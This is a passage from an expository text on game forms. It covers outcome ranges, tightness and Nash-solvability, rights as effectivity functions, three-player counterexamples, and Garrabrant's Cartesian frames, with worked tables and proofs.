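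If the warehouse let the junior robot keep the gate closed when it sees an obstacle, the junior robot's ranges would be {closed} and {open, closed}. This would violate condition 3, because the senior robot has the range {open}, which shares no outcome with {closed}. The warehouse can't give the junior robot this power without taking away the senior robot's power to open the gate alone.

If it does, we can give each robot the ranges {closed} and {open, closed}, which meet all three conditions. These are the ranges in VETO, with "closed" for a and "open" for b. To apply Ciardelli's construction, we number "closed" 0 and "open" 1. A robot that picks {closed} closes the gate whatever its number, so that choice needs only one row or column.

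| | Junior: {closed} | Junior: {open, closed}, 0 | Junior: {open, closed}, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Senior: {closed}** | closed | closed | closed |
| **Senior: {open, closed}, 0** | closed | closed | open |
| **Senior: {open, closed}, 1** | closed | open | closed |

The four cells at the bottom right form a MATCHING table. In VETO, two robots that both want the gate open only need to avoid closing it, but here they must also pick different numbers. Van Benthem and colleagues use the same pair of tables, apart from labels and a repeated column, to show that two different games can have identical ranges. The ranges record what each robot leaves open, but not how hard it is for the robots to coordinate.

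### Incompatible actions and chance

Another result extends the theorem beyond ordinary tables. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), in *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames*, consider games that may lack any of three standard properties:

- Seriality means that players always have an action available. It fails when a game has ended.
- Independence means that players can combine any of their available actions. It fails for two people and one chair, since either can sit but they can't both sit.
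- Determinism means that the players' actions together fix a single outcome. It fails if Alice tilts a table with a vase on it, because the vase may or may not fall.

Each property may hold or fail, which gives eight classes of games. For two players, Chen and colleagues find the exact conditions on the ranges in every class. These conditions cover the ranges of Alice, of Bob, of both together and of the empty coalition. Four of them apply to all eight classes:

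1. The empty coalition has at most one range.
2. No range is empty.
3. Each range of a coalition lies inside some range of every smaller coalition within it.
4. Each range of a coalition is a union of ranges of any larger coalition that contains it.

Each of the three properties adds a condition. Seriality requires every coalition to have a range. Determinism requires every range of the two players together to contain just one outcome. Independence requires that, for any range of Alice's and any range of Bob's, some range of the two together lies inside both.

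In the chair example, the possible outcomes are that Alice sits, Bob sits or nobody sits. Alice's ranges are {Alice sits} and {Bob sits, nobody sits}, and Bob's are {Bob sits} and {Alice sits, nobody sits}. No ordinary table has these ranges, because {Alice sits} and {Bob sits} don't overlap, which violates Ciardelli's third condition. But the ranges meet the four general conditions, because the players together can produce each outcome by itself, and each individual range is a union of these single outcomes. A game without independence can therefore have these ranges.

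Without determinism, a wide range no longer shows that a player has left something to the others. If Alice tilts the table, her range may be {vase stands, vase breaks} even though Bob has no influence on the vase. To see what she leaves to Bob, we have to compare her range with the joint ranges of her action and each of Bob's. If Bob's action could settle what happens to the vase, some of these joint ranges would contain only one outcome. If chance alone decides, each joint range is still {vase stands, vase breaks}.

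To prove that the conditions are sufficient, Chen and colleagues build a game from the ranges. Because independence may fail, they can choose which pairs of actions are available, but every action must have enough partners to reach its whole range. Those partners must have partners too, and this could go on forever. To avoid this, they make three groups of actions for each player. They pair actions in group 1 with the other player's group 2, group 2 with group 3, and group 3 with group 1. Each new pair receives a joint range inside both players' ranges, so it never adds an outcome that either action should exclude. Finally, they make every remaining pair available if some joint range fits inside both players' ranges.

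In the March 2026 full version of the paper, Chen and colleagues also derive matching results for forceable sets in all eight classes. With three or more players, the conditions on ranges are no longer sufficient, because the ranges of overlapping coalitions must also be compatible.

### When two games give the same powers

Van Benthem and colleagues ask when two games count as the same. They compare TURN-TAKING, in which Alice either takes a or lets Bob pick between b and c, with a game in which Bob moves first by offering Alice b or c, and she either accepts or takes a instead.

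| | Bob offers b | Bob offers c |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice refuses both** | a | a |
| **Alice accepts only b** | b | a |
| **Alice accepts only c** | a | c |
| **Alice accepts both** | b | c |

In both games, Bob's ranges are {a, b} and {a, c}, and Alice's smallest forceable sets are {a} and {b, c}. This match is an instance of the distributive law in logic, by which "a or (b and c)" is equivalent to "(a or b) and (a or c)". But in the second game Alice has two more ranges, {a, b} and {a, c}. If she accepts only b, for example, Bob decides between a and b. She can't leave him this choice in TURN-TAKING, because a can no longer occur once she passes it up.

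The games are therefore equivalent if we compare forceable sets, but not if we compare ranges, which van Benthem and colleagues call basic powers. Bisimulation, an even stricter comparison, matches the game trees move by move. It also distinguishes the two games, because only TURN-TAKING has a position where Bob chooses directly between the outcomes b and c.

We can compute the ranges of a large game from those of its parts. If Alice starts by choosing between two games, her ranges are those she has in either game, and each of Bob's ranges is the union of one from each game. Adding a choice between two copies of the same game can therefore change the ranges. Suppose Bob picks b or c, so his ranges are {b} and {c}. If Alice first chooses between two copies of this game, Bob can plan to pick b in one copy and c in the other. This adds the range {b, c} but doesn't change which sets he can force.

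Van Benthem and colleagues also consider game trees where the players see all earlier moves and different endpoints may have the same outcome. They conjecture that two players' ranges come from such a tree exactly when the ranges meet the conditions for a table and leave no gap.

The conjecture holds for the veto vote between three candidates, where both players have the ranges {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. In a suitable tree, Alice first either lets Bob pick between a and b or offers him c. If he declines c, Alice picks between a and b. The strategies in this tree give each player exactly those three ranges.

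However, the conjecture is false for finite trees. Suppose each player has the ranges {a} and {a, b, c}, so that each can either guarantee a or leave all three outcomes open. These ranges meet the conditions for a table, and there is no gap, because each player can force every set that contains a. But no finite tree has these ranges. Suppose one did, and take such a tree with as few positions as possible. Let Alice move first, and consider a branch in which b can still occur.

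1. Any range Alice has in this branch is also one of her ranges in the whole game, so it is {a} or {a, b, c}. Bob can guarantee a in the whole game, so he can guarantee it in every branch.
2. Suppose Alice couldn't guarantee a in this branch. Her only range there would be {a, b, c}, so she couldn't rule out b. Since finite trees are tight, Bob could force b in this branch. If he did so and guaranteed a in every other branch, his range would be {a, b}, or {b} if there were no other branches. Neither is one of his ranges, so Alice can guarantee a in this branch.
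3. All of Bob's ranges in this branch must therefore contain a. He can combine each of them with a guarantee of a in every other branch, so each is also one of his ranges in the whole game.
4. Since b can occur in this branch, both players have the range {a, b, c} there as well as {a}. The branch is therefore a smaller tree with the same ranges, which contradicts the choice of the tree.

### Control as settling a question

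The ranges also let us define control over one aspect of an outcome. In Ciardelli's example, Alice moulds an animal out of clay while Bob picks a color without seeing what she is making. She can make a cat, a dog or a cow, and he can paint it red, blue or green, so there are nine possible outcomes. Alice determines the animal's shape and Bob its color, so if their little brother asks for a red cat and gets a blue one, he should complain to Bob.

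Alice determines the answer to the question of what shape the animal is, rather than a particular fact, such as that it is a cat. A set of outcomes settles a question if one answer is correct for every outcome in the set. By Ciardelli's definition, a player determines a question if the set of all possible outcomes doesn't settle it but each of the player's ranges does. If Alice moulds a cat, her range is {red cat, blue cat, green cat}, which settles the shape but not the color.

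We can apply the definition to the four tables. For each player, the next table gives the most informative question that the player determines.

| | Alice determines | Bob determines |
|---|---|---|
| TURN-TAKING | whether a occurs | whether it is b or c, if it isn't a |
| INDEPENDENT | whether it is in {a, b} or {c, d} | whether it is in {a, c} or {b, d} |
| MATCHING | nothing | nothing |
| VETO | nothing | nothing |

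Bob's question in TURN-TAKING is conditional. His range {a, b} settles that the outcome is b if it isn't a, but not whether b occurs. The answers "b if not a" and "c if not a" overlap, since both are correct if a occurs. Ciardelli's logic allows questions with overlapping answers. If we allowed only questions whose answers exclude each other, we would have to conclude that Bob determines nothing, even though he picks between b and c whenever Alice lets him.

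Conditional questions also connect the definition to the map of separations. A player separates two outcomes p and q exactly when the player determines which of the two occurs, if either does. In INDEPENDENT, both players separate a from d, so both determine which of the two occurs, if either does.

Two players can't both determine a question that has at least two possible answers, if those answers exclude each other. If they could, Alice could choose a row whose range fits only one answer, and Bob could choose a column whose range fits only another. Those ranges would have no outcome in common, but a row and a column always share the outcome where they cross.

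Determining whether something happens takes more than being able to guarantee it. In VETO, Alice can guarantee that the motion fails, but she doesn't determine whether it fails, because voting in favor leaves that open. Even full control, the power to guarantee either result, isn't enough. The senior robot has full control of the gate whether or not delegation works. It determines whether the gate is open if delegation fails, but not if delegation works, because then it can leave the decision to the junior robot.

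The definition thus puts this robot in the same class as the players in MATCHING, who can't guarantee anything. This makes some sense if we want to know who decided in a particular case, because a closed gate may be the junior robot's decision. But it is too strict as a measure of how much control the senior robot has, since an extra option shouldn't reduce its control. Ciardelli leaves open how to express that an agent partly influences the answer to a question without determining it.

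### Logics of forcing and enabling

Goranko and Enqvist's 2018 logic, which describes what a group can secure while enabling others to reach their goals, also depends on exact ranges. Its formula [C](φ; ψ₁, …, ψₖ) means that coalition C has an action that guarantees φ and leaves each of ψ₁ to ψₖ possible. For the senior robot, [senior](true; open, closed) holds only if delegation works. Coalition Logic cannot express this difference. Chen and colleagues note that Coalition Logic has the same valid formulas whether we interpret it with forceable sets or with ranges.

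Ciardelli shows that, for individual players, statements about determining questions can be translated into Goranko and Enqvist's logic and back. For example, Alice's action always settles whether p is true if she has no action that leaves both p and its negation possible, written ¬[Alice](true; p, ¬p). To say also that the matter isn't settled in advance, we add that p and its negation are both possible.

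The translation can make formulas much longer. For a question with several answers, it lists the negation of each answer. The question about the animal's shape needs only three entries, but a question about ten separate yes-or-no features has 2^10 = 1,024 complete answers. Ciardelli conjectures that some formulas must grow exponentially in any translation.

The three conditions on ranges become axioms in Ciardelli's logic. Together with the axioms for questions and conditionals, they are enough to prove every valid formula, and an algorithm can decide whether a formula is valid. Goranko and Enqvist also proposed axioms for their logic, but Ciardelli reports that their completeness proof contains a mistake, which they acknowledge. Chen and colleagues report that a 2026 proof settles the two-player case and that the general case is still open.

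### Is a right a power or a freedom?

Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about which part of a game form represents a right. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen defined rights in terms of preferences. Under his definition, if two outcomes differ only in a matter that is Alice's own business, and she prefers one, society should not choose the other.

In a standard example, Alice and Bob each wear a white or blue shirt, as in INDEPENDENT. Both wear white in outcome a, only Bob wears blue in b, only Alice wears blue in c, and both wear blue in d. Suppose Alice wants their shirts to match and Bob wants them to differ. She ranks the outcomes a, d, c, b, from best to worst, and he ranks them c, b, a, d.

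On Sen's definition, Alice's and Bob's rights together rule out every outcome. Alice's right rules out c, because it differs from a only in her shirt and she prefers a. It also rules out b, because she prefers d. Bob's right rules out a, because he prefers b, and d, because he prefers c. This is an example of the Gibbard paradox, and the same cycle of preferences means the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

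Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura argued in 1992 that a right is instead a freedom to choose among permitted strategies. Suppose Alice and Bob dress without seeing each other. Alice wears blue to avoid b, her worst outcome, and Bob wears white to avoid d, his worst outcome. The result is c, although Alice would have preferred to wear white if she had known Bob's choice. Under Sen's definition, this violates her right, even though nobody stopped her from wearing white.

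Peter Gärdenfors had proposed another alternative in 1981. Peleg and Peters explain in *Constitutions, effectivity functions, and game forms* (2010) that a right in this sense is a set of outcomes, and a group has the right if it is legally entitled to an outcome in that set. Alice's right to choose her shirt then consists of the sets {a, b}, in which she wears white, and {c, d}, in which she wears blue. Under mild conditions, a system of such rights is an effectivity function.

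*Nash Consistent Representation of Constitutions* (Peleg, Peters and Storcken, 2001) treats the effectivity function as a constitution and a game form as a way to put it into practice. The game form should give every group the same power as the constitution does and have an equilibrium whatever people prefer. No finite table can meet both requirements when Alice and Bob each have the right to choose their own shirt. Any table that gives them exactly these powers has the gap {a, d}, so it has no equilibrium for some preferences.

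The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same rules. If Bob dresses after seeing Alice, both are still free to choose their own shirts, but Bob gains the power to guarantee a match, which is why Peleg objects to this arrangement. Rules can also preserve every forceable set but replace the act that people care about. In Peleg's general construction, Alice would submit a proposal, a number and a selection plan instead of taking a shirt from her wardrobe. She could still guarantee that she wears white, but someone who sees the right as a freedom to act might say she had lost it.

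Exact ranges capture a part of this freedom that forceable sets miss. Suppose Alice may also let Bob pick her shirt. This doesn't change what either of them can force, but it gives her a strategy with the range {a, b, c, d}. The new range represents her freedom to leave the choice to him.

Sen replied in 1992 that the game-form account postpones the main question of how society decides which strategies to permit. To decide whether Alice may smoke next to Bob, for example, we have to consider what the smoke does to him, so outcomes matter again. Deb (2004), in *Rights as alternative game forms*, narrows the disagreement by distinguishing three dimensions of rights: protocol, autonomy and power. Deb shows that in games where players see all earlier moves, the effectivity function captures everything relevant to rights if a certain condition holds. One can read this condition as a version of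 individual liberty, but also as a rejection of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter.

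## What changes with three or more players

If Carol joins Alice and Bob, it may take two players together to stop the third, so the definition of tightness has to cover coalitions. A game form with any number of players is tight if a coalition can force an outcome in a given set exactly when the other players together cannot force an outcome outside that set. With three players, we can merge any two into one player who faces the third, which gives three two-player tables. The game form is tight if all three tables are tight.

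A problem from Gurvich, in *Nash Equilibria*, shows how little one player may be able to force against two. Three people take turns removing one to five matches from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last match does the dishes. Any two of them can make the third do the dishes. For example, if the third person starts, they leave between five and nine matches. The next player reduces the pile to between two and six, and the one after that leaves the third person a single match. For each possible loser, there is an equilibrium in which the other two carry out this kind of plan. The loser can't escape, and the other two gain nothing by switching.

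For two players, tightness is equivalent to Nash-solvability, so each merged table of a tight game form has an equilibrium whatever the players' preferences. But a merged player has a single ranking of the outcomes, and Bob and Carol may rank them differently. For three separate players, neither tightness nor Nash-solvability implies the other.

### An equilibrium without tightness

Gurvich gives a small game form that always has an equilibrium but isn't tight. If we swap one player's strategies, it becomes a game in which Alice, Bob and Carol each show heads or tails. The outcome is b if all three coins match and a otherwise.

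| | Bob heads, Carol heads | Bob tails, Carol heads | Bob heads, Carol tails | Bob tails, Carol tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: heads** | b | a | a | a |
| **Alice: tails** | a | a | a | b |

Bob and Carol can force a by showing different coins, but they can't force b, because Alice may not match them. Alice can't force a, because the others may match her coin. So {b} is a gap, and by symmetry the other two merged tables have the same gap.

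The game still has an equilibrium whatever the players' preferences. If everyone likes b at least as much as a, it is an equilibrium for all three to show the same side. Otherwise somebody, say Alice, prefers a. Then it is an equilibrium for Alice to show heads and the others tails, because the outcome is a and only Alice could change it by switching alone, which she doesn't want to do.

In the merged table, where Bob and Carol act as one player, there is no equilibrium if Alice wants a and the pair wants b. For example, if Alice shows heads and the others show tails, the pair would switch both coins to heads. Bob and Carol can't make this joint switch as separate players, because an equilibrium only has to withstand switches by one player at a time.

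### Tightness without an equilibrium

In 1975, Gurvich gave the first example of a tight game form without this guarantee of an equilibrium. It had three players with two, two and four strategies. *A three-person chess-like game without Nash equilibria* (Boros, Gurvich and colleagues, 2016) reports that Andrew Volgin found one of the smallest possible size in 2012, in which each of the three players has only two strategies. The following table is another example of that size.

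| | Bob left, Carol front | Bob right, Carol front | Bob left, Carol back | Bob right, Carol back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: top** | a | a | c | b |
| **Alice: bottom** | a | b | d | b |

To check that the game form is tight, we list, for each player, the smallest sets of outcomes that the player can force alone and the smallest sets that the other two can force together.

| | Alone | The other two together |
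|---|---|---|
| Alice | {a, b, c}; {a, b, d} | {a}; {b}; {c, d} |
| Bob | {a, b}; {a, c, d} | {a}; {b, c}; {b, d} |
| Carol | {a, b}; {b, c, d} | {b}; {a, c}; {a, d} |

In each row, the sets on the right are exactly the minimal sets that share an outcome with every set on the left, so there are no gaps.

Now suppose that, from best to worst, Alice ranks the outcomes b, a, c, d, Bob ranks them a, d, b, c, and Carol ranks them c, d, a, b. In every cell, somebody gains by switching:

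| | Bob left, Carol front | Bob right, Carol front | Bob left, Carol back | Bob right, Carol back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: top** | Carol gets c | Alice gets b | Bob gets b | Carol gets a |
| **Alice: bottom** | Carol gets d | Bob gets a | Alice gets c | Bob gets d |

The two-player proof starts with Alice's safest row, which is top because it rules out d. It then needs a reply that gives neither Alice nor her opponent a reason to switch. Here, three joint replies by Bob and Carol give Alice no reason to switch: left and front (outcome a), right and back (b), and left and back (c). But Carol would switch from the first two and Bob from the third, so the proof breaks down.

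If we fix any one player's strategy in this table, the remaining two always have an equilibrium, since each of the six smaller tables has a constant row or column. An equilibrium can be missing only when all three players are free to switch. *From winning strategy to Nash equilibrium* (2012) describes another three-player structure with this feature. In that structure, any two players can together enforce any of three outcomes, but if each player wants a different outcome, there is no equilibrium.

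It took longer to find a game form that is Nash-solvable but not tight. Gurvich claimed in 1975 that none existed, but Vladimir Danilov produced a counterexample in 1987.

### Game trees and games with cycles

A finite game tree still has an equilibrium with three or more players, because we can still find one by working backwards from the end. Suppose Carol chooses whether Alice or Bob moves next. Alice would pick between a and b, and Bob between c and d. If Alice prefers a to b and Bob prefers d to c, Carol only has to compare a with d. The method doesn't need the players to have opposed interests or to form coalitions.

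It does need a last position to start from. Boros and colleagues found a game in which the players see every move, but two positions can lead back to each other, and for some preferences there is no equilibrium. It works as follows:

- Alice moves first and hands the game to Bob or Carol.
- If Alice chooses Bob, he either ends the game with outcome a or continues to a second position of his own.
- At this second position, Bob either ends the game with b or passes to Carol.
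- Carol either ends the game with c or passes to Bob's second position.

If Bob and Carol keep passing to each other, the game never ends, which counts as a fourth outcome. Alice prefers b and endless play to a, and a to c. Bob prefers c to a, a to b, and b to endless play. Carol prefers a and endless play to c, and c to b. A strategy fixes one move for each of a player's positions, so there are 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations. We can rule them all out by considering Carol's two strategies.

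1. Suppose Carol ends the game with c whenever she can. Bob can then get c, his favorite, by always continuing and passing, so the outcome of an equilibrium would have to be c. If Bob does always continue and pass, Carol prefers to pass back and make the game endless. If he doesn't, Alice must have handed the game to Carol, and she would do better to choose Bob and get a or b.
2. Suppose Carol passes back. Bob won't accept endless play, because he can get b. If the outcome is a, Alice does better by choosing Carol, which leads to b or endless play. If it is b and Alice chose Bob, he does better by ending the game with a. If it is b and Alice chose Carol, Carol does better by ending the game with c.

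This game form is also tight. The usual two-player argument shows that any coalition can either reach the outcomes it wants or be kept from them by the other players, however many players are on each side. *A counterexample to conjecture "Catch 22"* (2024) notes that tightness holds for any number of players even if endless plays count as different outcomes when they get stuck in different parts of the network. It also notes that games of this kind without an equilibrium are rare.

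Whether the example has an equilibrium depends on what counts as a strategy. Gurvich points out that one exists if players' moves may depend on earlier moves as well as the current position. Boros and colleagues show that there is still no equilibrium if players instead draw a new random move every time they reach a position, for any payoffs that fit the rankings above. Nash's theorem doesn't apply because the payoffs can jump when a probability changes slightly. If Bob always passes, the game is certain to end eventually when Carol passes with probability 99 percent, but it never ends when she always passes.

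Alice and Carol both like endless play in this example. Boros and colleagues left open whether a game can lack an equilibrium when endless play is every player's worst outcome. They conjectured that such a game exists, although it might be much larger.

### A stronger condition: total tightness

A two-player game form is totally tight if every two-by-two table formed by two of its rows and two of its columns has a constant row or column. This means each of these small tables is tight. If one had no constant row or column, the outcomes on either diagonal would form a gap, because every row and column would contain one outcome from that diagonal and one outside it. TURN-TAKING and VETO are totally tight, but INDEPENDENT and MATCHING are not.

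Total tightness is stricter than tightness. In the veto vote between three candidates, all eight ways to settle the ties are tight, but only the two that we can always solve by discarding strategies are totally tight.

With alphabetical tie-breaking, for example, b wins if both players strike a, a wins if both strike b, and c wins if one strikes a and the other strikes b. These four cells have no constant row or column. If Alice wants c to win and Bob wants anyone else, they can keep switching among these cells forever, because Alice gains by striking a different candidate from Bob, and Bob gains by striking the same candidate as Alice. The game has an equilibrium, in which Bob strikes c, but players who only look for an improvement may never reach it.

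A game form is acyclic if it never allows such a loop, whatever the players' preferences. Boros, Gurvich and colleagues (2008) prove in *Acyclic or totally tight, two-person game forms; characterization and main properties* that a two-player game form is acyclic if and only if it is totally tight. They also prove that every totally tight game form can be solved by discarding strategies, and is therefore Nash-solvable.

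With more players, total tightness requires the same condition of each table in which a coalition opposes everyone else. Several of the implications then fail:

| Implication | Two players | Three players | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight → Nash-solvable | yes | no | no |
| Acyclic → tight | yes | no | no |
| Totally tight → acyclic | yes | no | no |
| Totally tight → solvable by discarding | yes | no | no |
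| Totally tight → Nash-solvable | yes | yes | open |
| Solvable by discarding → tight and Nash-solvable | yes | yes | yes |

The coin game explains the second line. The game is acyclic because once a player has switched to turn b into a, only that player could turn it back. But it isn't tight, so it isn't totally tight either.

*Total tightness implies Nash-solvability for three-person game forms* (Boros, Čepek and Gurvich, 2012) proves that every totally tight three-player game form is Nash-solvable. Whether this holds for four or more players was still open in Gurvich's 2018 survey. The three-player result is useful in practice because total tightness can be tested in polynomial time, while testing Nash-solvability directly is computationally hard (*Separable discrete functions*, 2017). A game form that passes the easier test needs no further check, but one that fails may still be Nash-solvable,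 like the coin game.

### Can three players each separate a different pair?

Liu and Tang's theorem is about which outcomes each player separates, and it doesn't involve preferences. If we know which single player separates each pair of outcomes, we can try to build a table. A player's strategies are all the sets of outcomes that the player doesn't separate from each other and that can't be enlarged without adding an outcome the player does separate from one already in the set. Every player picks one of these sets, and the outcome is whatever the chosen sets have in common.

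The sets that the players pick never have two outcomes in common, because for any two outcomes, some player separates them and can't have picked a set that contains both. But the sets may have no outcome in common, in which case the rules don't determine what happens. If every combination of sets has a common outcome, the map gives a rectangular game form. Every game tree meets this condition, and so does the pinwheel, whose rows and columns are exactly these sets.

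Liu and Tang prove that no map that passes the test contains the pattern Δ, which is three outcomes where a different player separates each pair. Suppose Alice separates p from q, Bob separates q from r, and Carol separates r from p. If these are the only outcomes, Alice can pick {q, r}, Bob {p, r} and Carol {p, q}, but no outcome is in all three sets.

Adding more outcomes can't fix this, though that is less obvious. We prove the theorem by induction on the number of outcomes, so we assume it holds for all maps with fewer outcomes.

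1. We extend the three sets above until no more outcomes can be added. If they still have nothing in common, we are done. Otherwise they share a new outcome, x. Bob and Carol don't separate x from p, since both have sets that contain x and p, so Alice does. In the same way, Bob separates x from q, and Carol separates x from r.
2. We repeat this with {p, r} for Alice, {p, q} for Bob and {q, r} for Carol. If these sets can't be extended without gaining a common outcome, there is an outcome y that Carol separates from p, Alice from q and Bob from r.
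3. Some player separates x from y. If it is Alice, then x, y and r form another Δ, because Carol separates x from r and Bob separates y from r. If it is Bob or Carol, we use p or q instead of r.
4. Suppose it is Alice. We remove every outcome that Bob separates from x. This removes q but keeps x, y and r, so the smaller map still contains Δ. By induction, it has a combination of sets with nothing in common.
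5. We restore the removed outcomes and extend the sets again. Bob's set contains x, because he separates x from nothing in the smaller map, so none of the removed outcomes can join it. Alice's and Carol's sets can gain only removed outcomes. The three sets therefore still have nothing in common.

If there are more than three players, we combine them into three groups, each containing one of the players who separate a pair in Δ, and apply the same result. Andrey Gol'berg found this reduction to three players by 1975. Gurvich stated the conjecture in his 1978 thesis, and Steven Jaslar later checked by computer that it holds for three players and up to twelve outcomes. *More on discrete convexity* (2023) still listed it as open. Liu and Tang proved it in August 2026 in a paper of a few pages, with some help from ChatGPT on technical details.

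The theorem rules out Δ but not Π, the pattern in the pinwheel, so a map that passes the test need not come from a game tree. Such a map does break down into nested parts, and in each part at most two players do the separating. For any number of players, a map passes exactly when it doesn't contain Δ and it passes the two-player test for each player against all the others merged into one. This reduces the problem to two players, but Gurvich and Naumova report that Tao, Yang and Zang proved in 2026 that the two-player test is coNP-complete.

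### When coalitions overlap

The exact ranges of outcomes that choices leave open are also harder to characterize with three players, because the two-player conditions are no longer enough. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues showed where these conditions fall short, using four outcomes, s, t, u and v, in a game that may also involve chance. The list of ranges is as follows.

| Coalition | Ranges |
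|---|---|
| Nobody | {s, t, u, v} |
| Alice | {s, t, u}; {s, t, v} |
| Bob | {s, t, u, v} |
| Carol | {s, t, u, v} |
| Alice and Bob | {s, t, u}; {s}; {t}; {v} |
| Alice and Carol | {s, t, v}; {s}; {t}; {u} |
| Bob and Carol | {s, t, u, v} |
| All three | {s, t}; {s}; {t}; {u}; {v} |

The list meets all the two-player conditions, which compare each coalition only with the larger coalitions that contain it.

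But no game has these ranges. All three players together have the range {s, t}, so some joint action of theirs leaves exactly s and t possible. Alice and Bob's part of that action must also leave s and t possible, and their only range that contains both is {s, t, u}. Likewise, Alice and Carol's part must have the range {s, t, v}. Alice's action is the same in both pairs, and on its own it must leave possible every outcome that is still possible when Bob or Carol joins her. It must therefore leave both u and v possible, but neither of Alice's ranges contains both.

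The ranges of overlapping coalitions must therefore fit one common system of joint actions. Chen and colleagues describe such a system using a set of labels, each standing for a complete joint action. For each player, they record which labels involve the same action, and for each label, which outcomes are possible. A coalition's range at a label is then the union of the outcomes of all labels in which its members act as they do at that label. A list of non-empty ranges comes from a game exactly when some system of labels produces every range on the list and no others.

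If players can combine their available actions freely, the system must meet one more requirement. For any two labels and any two coalitions with no member in common, there must be a label in which the first coalition acts as in the first label and the second coalition acts as in the second. If we drop this requirement, we can state the conditions without labels by choosing a range for each coalition and checking that the ranges fit together. Chen and colleagues show that the natural version of this check isn't sufficient when players can combine actions freely.

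Forceable sets avoid the problem. Chen and colleagues prove that, in the classes of games where actions need not combine freely, the two-player conditions on these sets carry over to any finite number of players. So we can check a list of what coalitions can guarantee by comparing the sets directly, but to check a list of what coalitions leave open, we also have to find joint actions that produce all the ranges together.

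## How the description of outcomes and the agent's boundary change what it controls

Suppose a dinner guest doesn't mind which wine comes with meat but cares which wine comes with fish. For this guest, outcomes a and b in INDEPENDENT are the same dinner. If we merge them, the top row contains a single outcome and the table becomes TURN-TAKING, which has no gaps. Alice and Bob still choose simultaneously, so the gaps have disappeared only because we describe the dinners in less detail.

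A guest who notices only whether the wine suits the food would merge a with d and b with c, which gives MATCHING. One who notices only whether there is fish with white wine would merge a, b and c, which gives VETO.

| Outcomes merged in INDEPENDENT | Resulting table | Tight | Rectangular |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | INDEPENDENT | no | yes |
| a with b | TURN-TAKING | yes | yes |
| a with d | top row a, b; bottom row c, a | no | no |
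| a with b and c | VETO | yes | no |
| a with b, and c with d | Alice decides alone | yes | yes |
| a with d, and b with c | MATCHING | no | no |

There are 15 ways to group the four outcomes. If we ignore relabeling and swaps of the players' roles, each grouping gives one of these six tables or a table with a single outcome.

### What survives when we merge outcomes

A tight game form stays tight however we merge its outcomes. To prove this, take any set Y of merged outcomes, and let X be the set of all the original outcomes merged into them. Because the original form is tight, either Alice has a row inside X or Bob has a column outside X. After the merger, the same row lies inside Y or the same column lies outside Y, so Y is not a gap.

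Gurvich and Naumova call this fact obvious and well known, but it saves them a separate proof. They show that a game with one endless outcome for each group of positions is tight. Merging those outcomes into one gives the version with a single endless outcome, so that version is tight too.

The proof works because a merger changes only the labels in the cells, not the rows or columns. Alice can force an event if one of her rows lies inside it, and the same row forces the event under every description that can express it. For example, she can guarantee meat whether or not the table also records the wine. A gap in the merged table is therefore a gap in the original table that we can still express. The gap {a, d} remains if we merge a with d. It disappears if we merge a with b, because every set of merged outcomes then contains both a and b or neither.

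Merging outcomes can, however, destroy rectangularity, because rectangularity is a condition on each single outcome and merging creates new ones. If we merge c into a in TURN-TAKING, a fills the top row and the bottom right cell, which do not form a block. The result is a veto table in which b requires both "bottom" and "left". A rectangular game form stays rectangular after we merge two outcomes if and only if their blocks use the same rows or the same columns, since only then do they form one larger block. In a reduced game tree, the two outcomes must be endpoints that follow directly from the same position.

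We can also add detail to the description of outcomes. Suppose the minutes of a meeting record only that a motion failed, as in VETO. If they also recorded both votes, the table would be INDEPENDENT. If they instead recorded Alice's objection, or Bob's when she had none, it would be TURN-TAKING.

Any table becomes rectangular if the description of outcomes records every player's strategy, because each outcome then fills a single cell. But if both players have at least two strategies, such a table always has gaps, meaning sets of outcomes that Bob cannot avoid and Alice cannot force. We can find one by choosing one cell from each column, not all in the same row. A game tree has an intermediate level of detail, since it distinguishes the endpoints but not strategies that differ only in plans that never came into play.

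### Cartesian frames

The theory of Cartesian frames, which Scott Garrabrant developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the same kind of table to study agency. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) defines a frame over a set W of possible worlds as a set of choices for an agent, a set of states of the environment, and a function that assigns a world to each pair of a choice and a state.

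A Cartesian frame is a game form with the agent in Alice's place and everything else that affects the result in Bob's. The columns can stand for the weather, other people or anything the agent is unsure of. A frame contains no preferences, and the theory assumes that the agent can freely choose any row. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) recommend the theory to philosophers as a way to study acts themselves, before using decision theory to rank them.

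Four definitions describe how an agent can relate to a set S of worlds:

- S is ensurable if some row lies entirely inside S. This is the same as being forceable.
- S is preventable if some row lies entirely outside S.
- S is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable, which is what Wang calls full control.
- S is observable if the agent can make its choice depend on S. For any two rows, the table must contain a row that copies the first wherever its own result is in S and copies the second wherever its own result is outside S.

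Garrabrant's main example is an agent that may carry an umbrella. The worlds are ur (umbrella, rain), us (umbrella, sun), nr (no umbrella, rain) and ns (no umbrella, sun).

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | ur | us |
| **No umbrella** | nr | ns |
| **Umbrella only in rain** | ur | ns |
| **Umbrella only in sun** | nr | us |

If the agent doesn't know the weather, it has only the first two rows, and the table is INDEPENDENT. It can ensure seven sets and controls two of them, {ur, us} and {nr, ns}, so it controls whether it carries an umbrella. It observes only the empty set and the set of all worlds, so it learns nothing.

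If the agent sees the weather first, it has all four rows. It can now ensure nine sets and controls four of them. The two that were missing from the smaller table are {ur, ns}, in which the umbrella fits the weather, and {nr, us}, in which it doesn't. The agent also observes whether it rains, because the table contains every combination of a choice for rain and a choice for sun.

The table does not determine which options are basic. We naturally start with "umbrella" and "no umbrella" and see the other two rows as policies built from them. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant's first post on the theory, points out that we could instead take fitting or defying the weather as the basic choice and treat "umbrella" as a policy that depends on the weather.

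In a third version, a meteor may strike before the agent is born. This adds a column with the same world, m, in every row. Every ensurable set must therefore contain m, and no set that contains m is preventable, so the agent controls nothing. It still observes whether it rains. By the definition, it also observes whether the meteor strikes, because all its rows agree in that column, so any row "copies" any other there.

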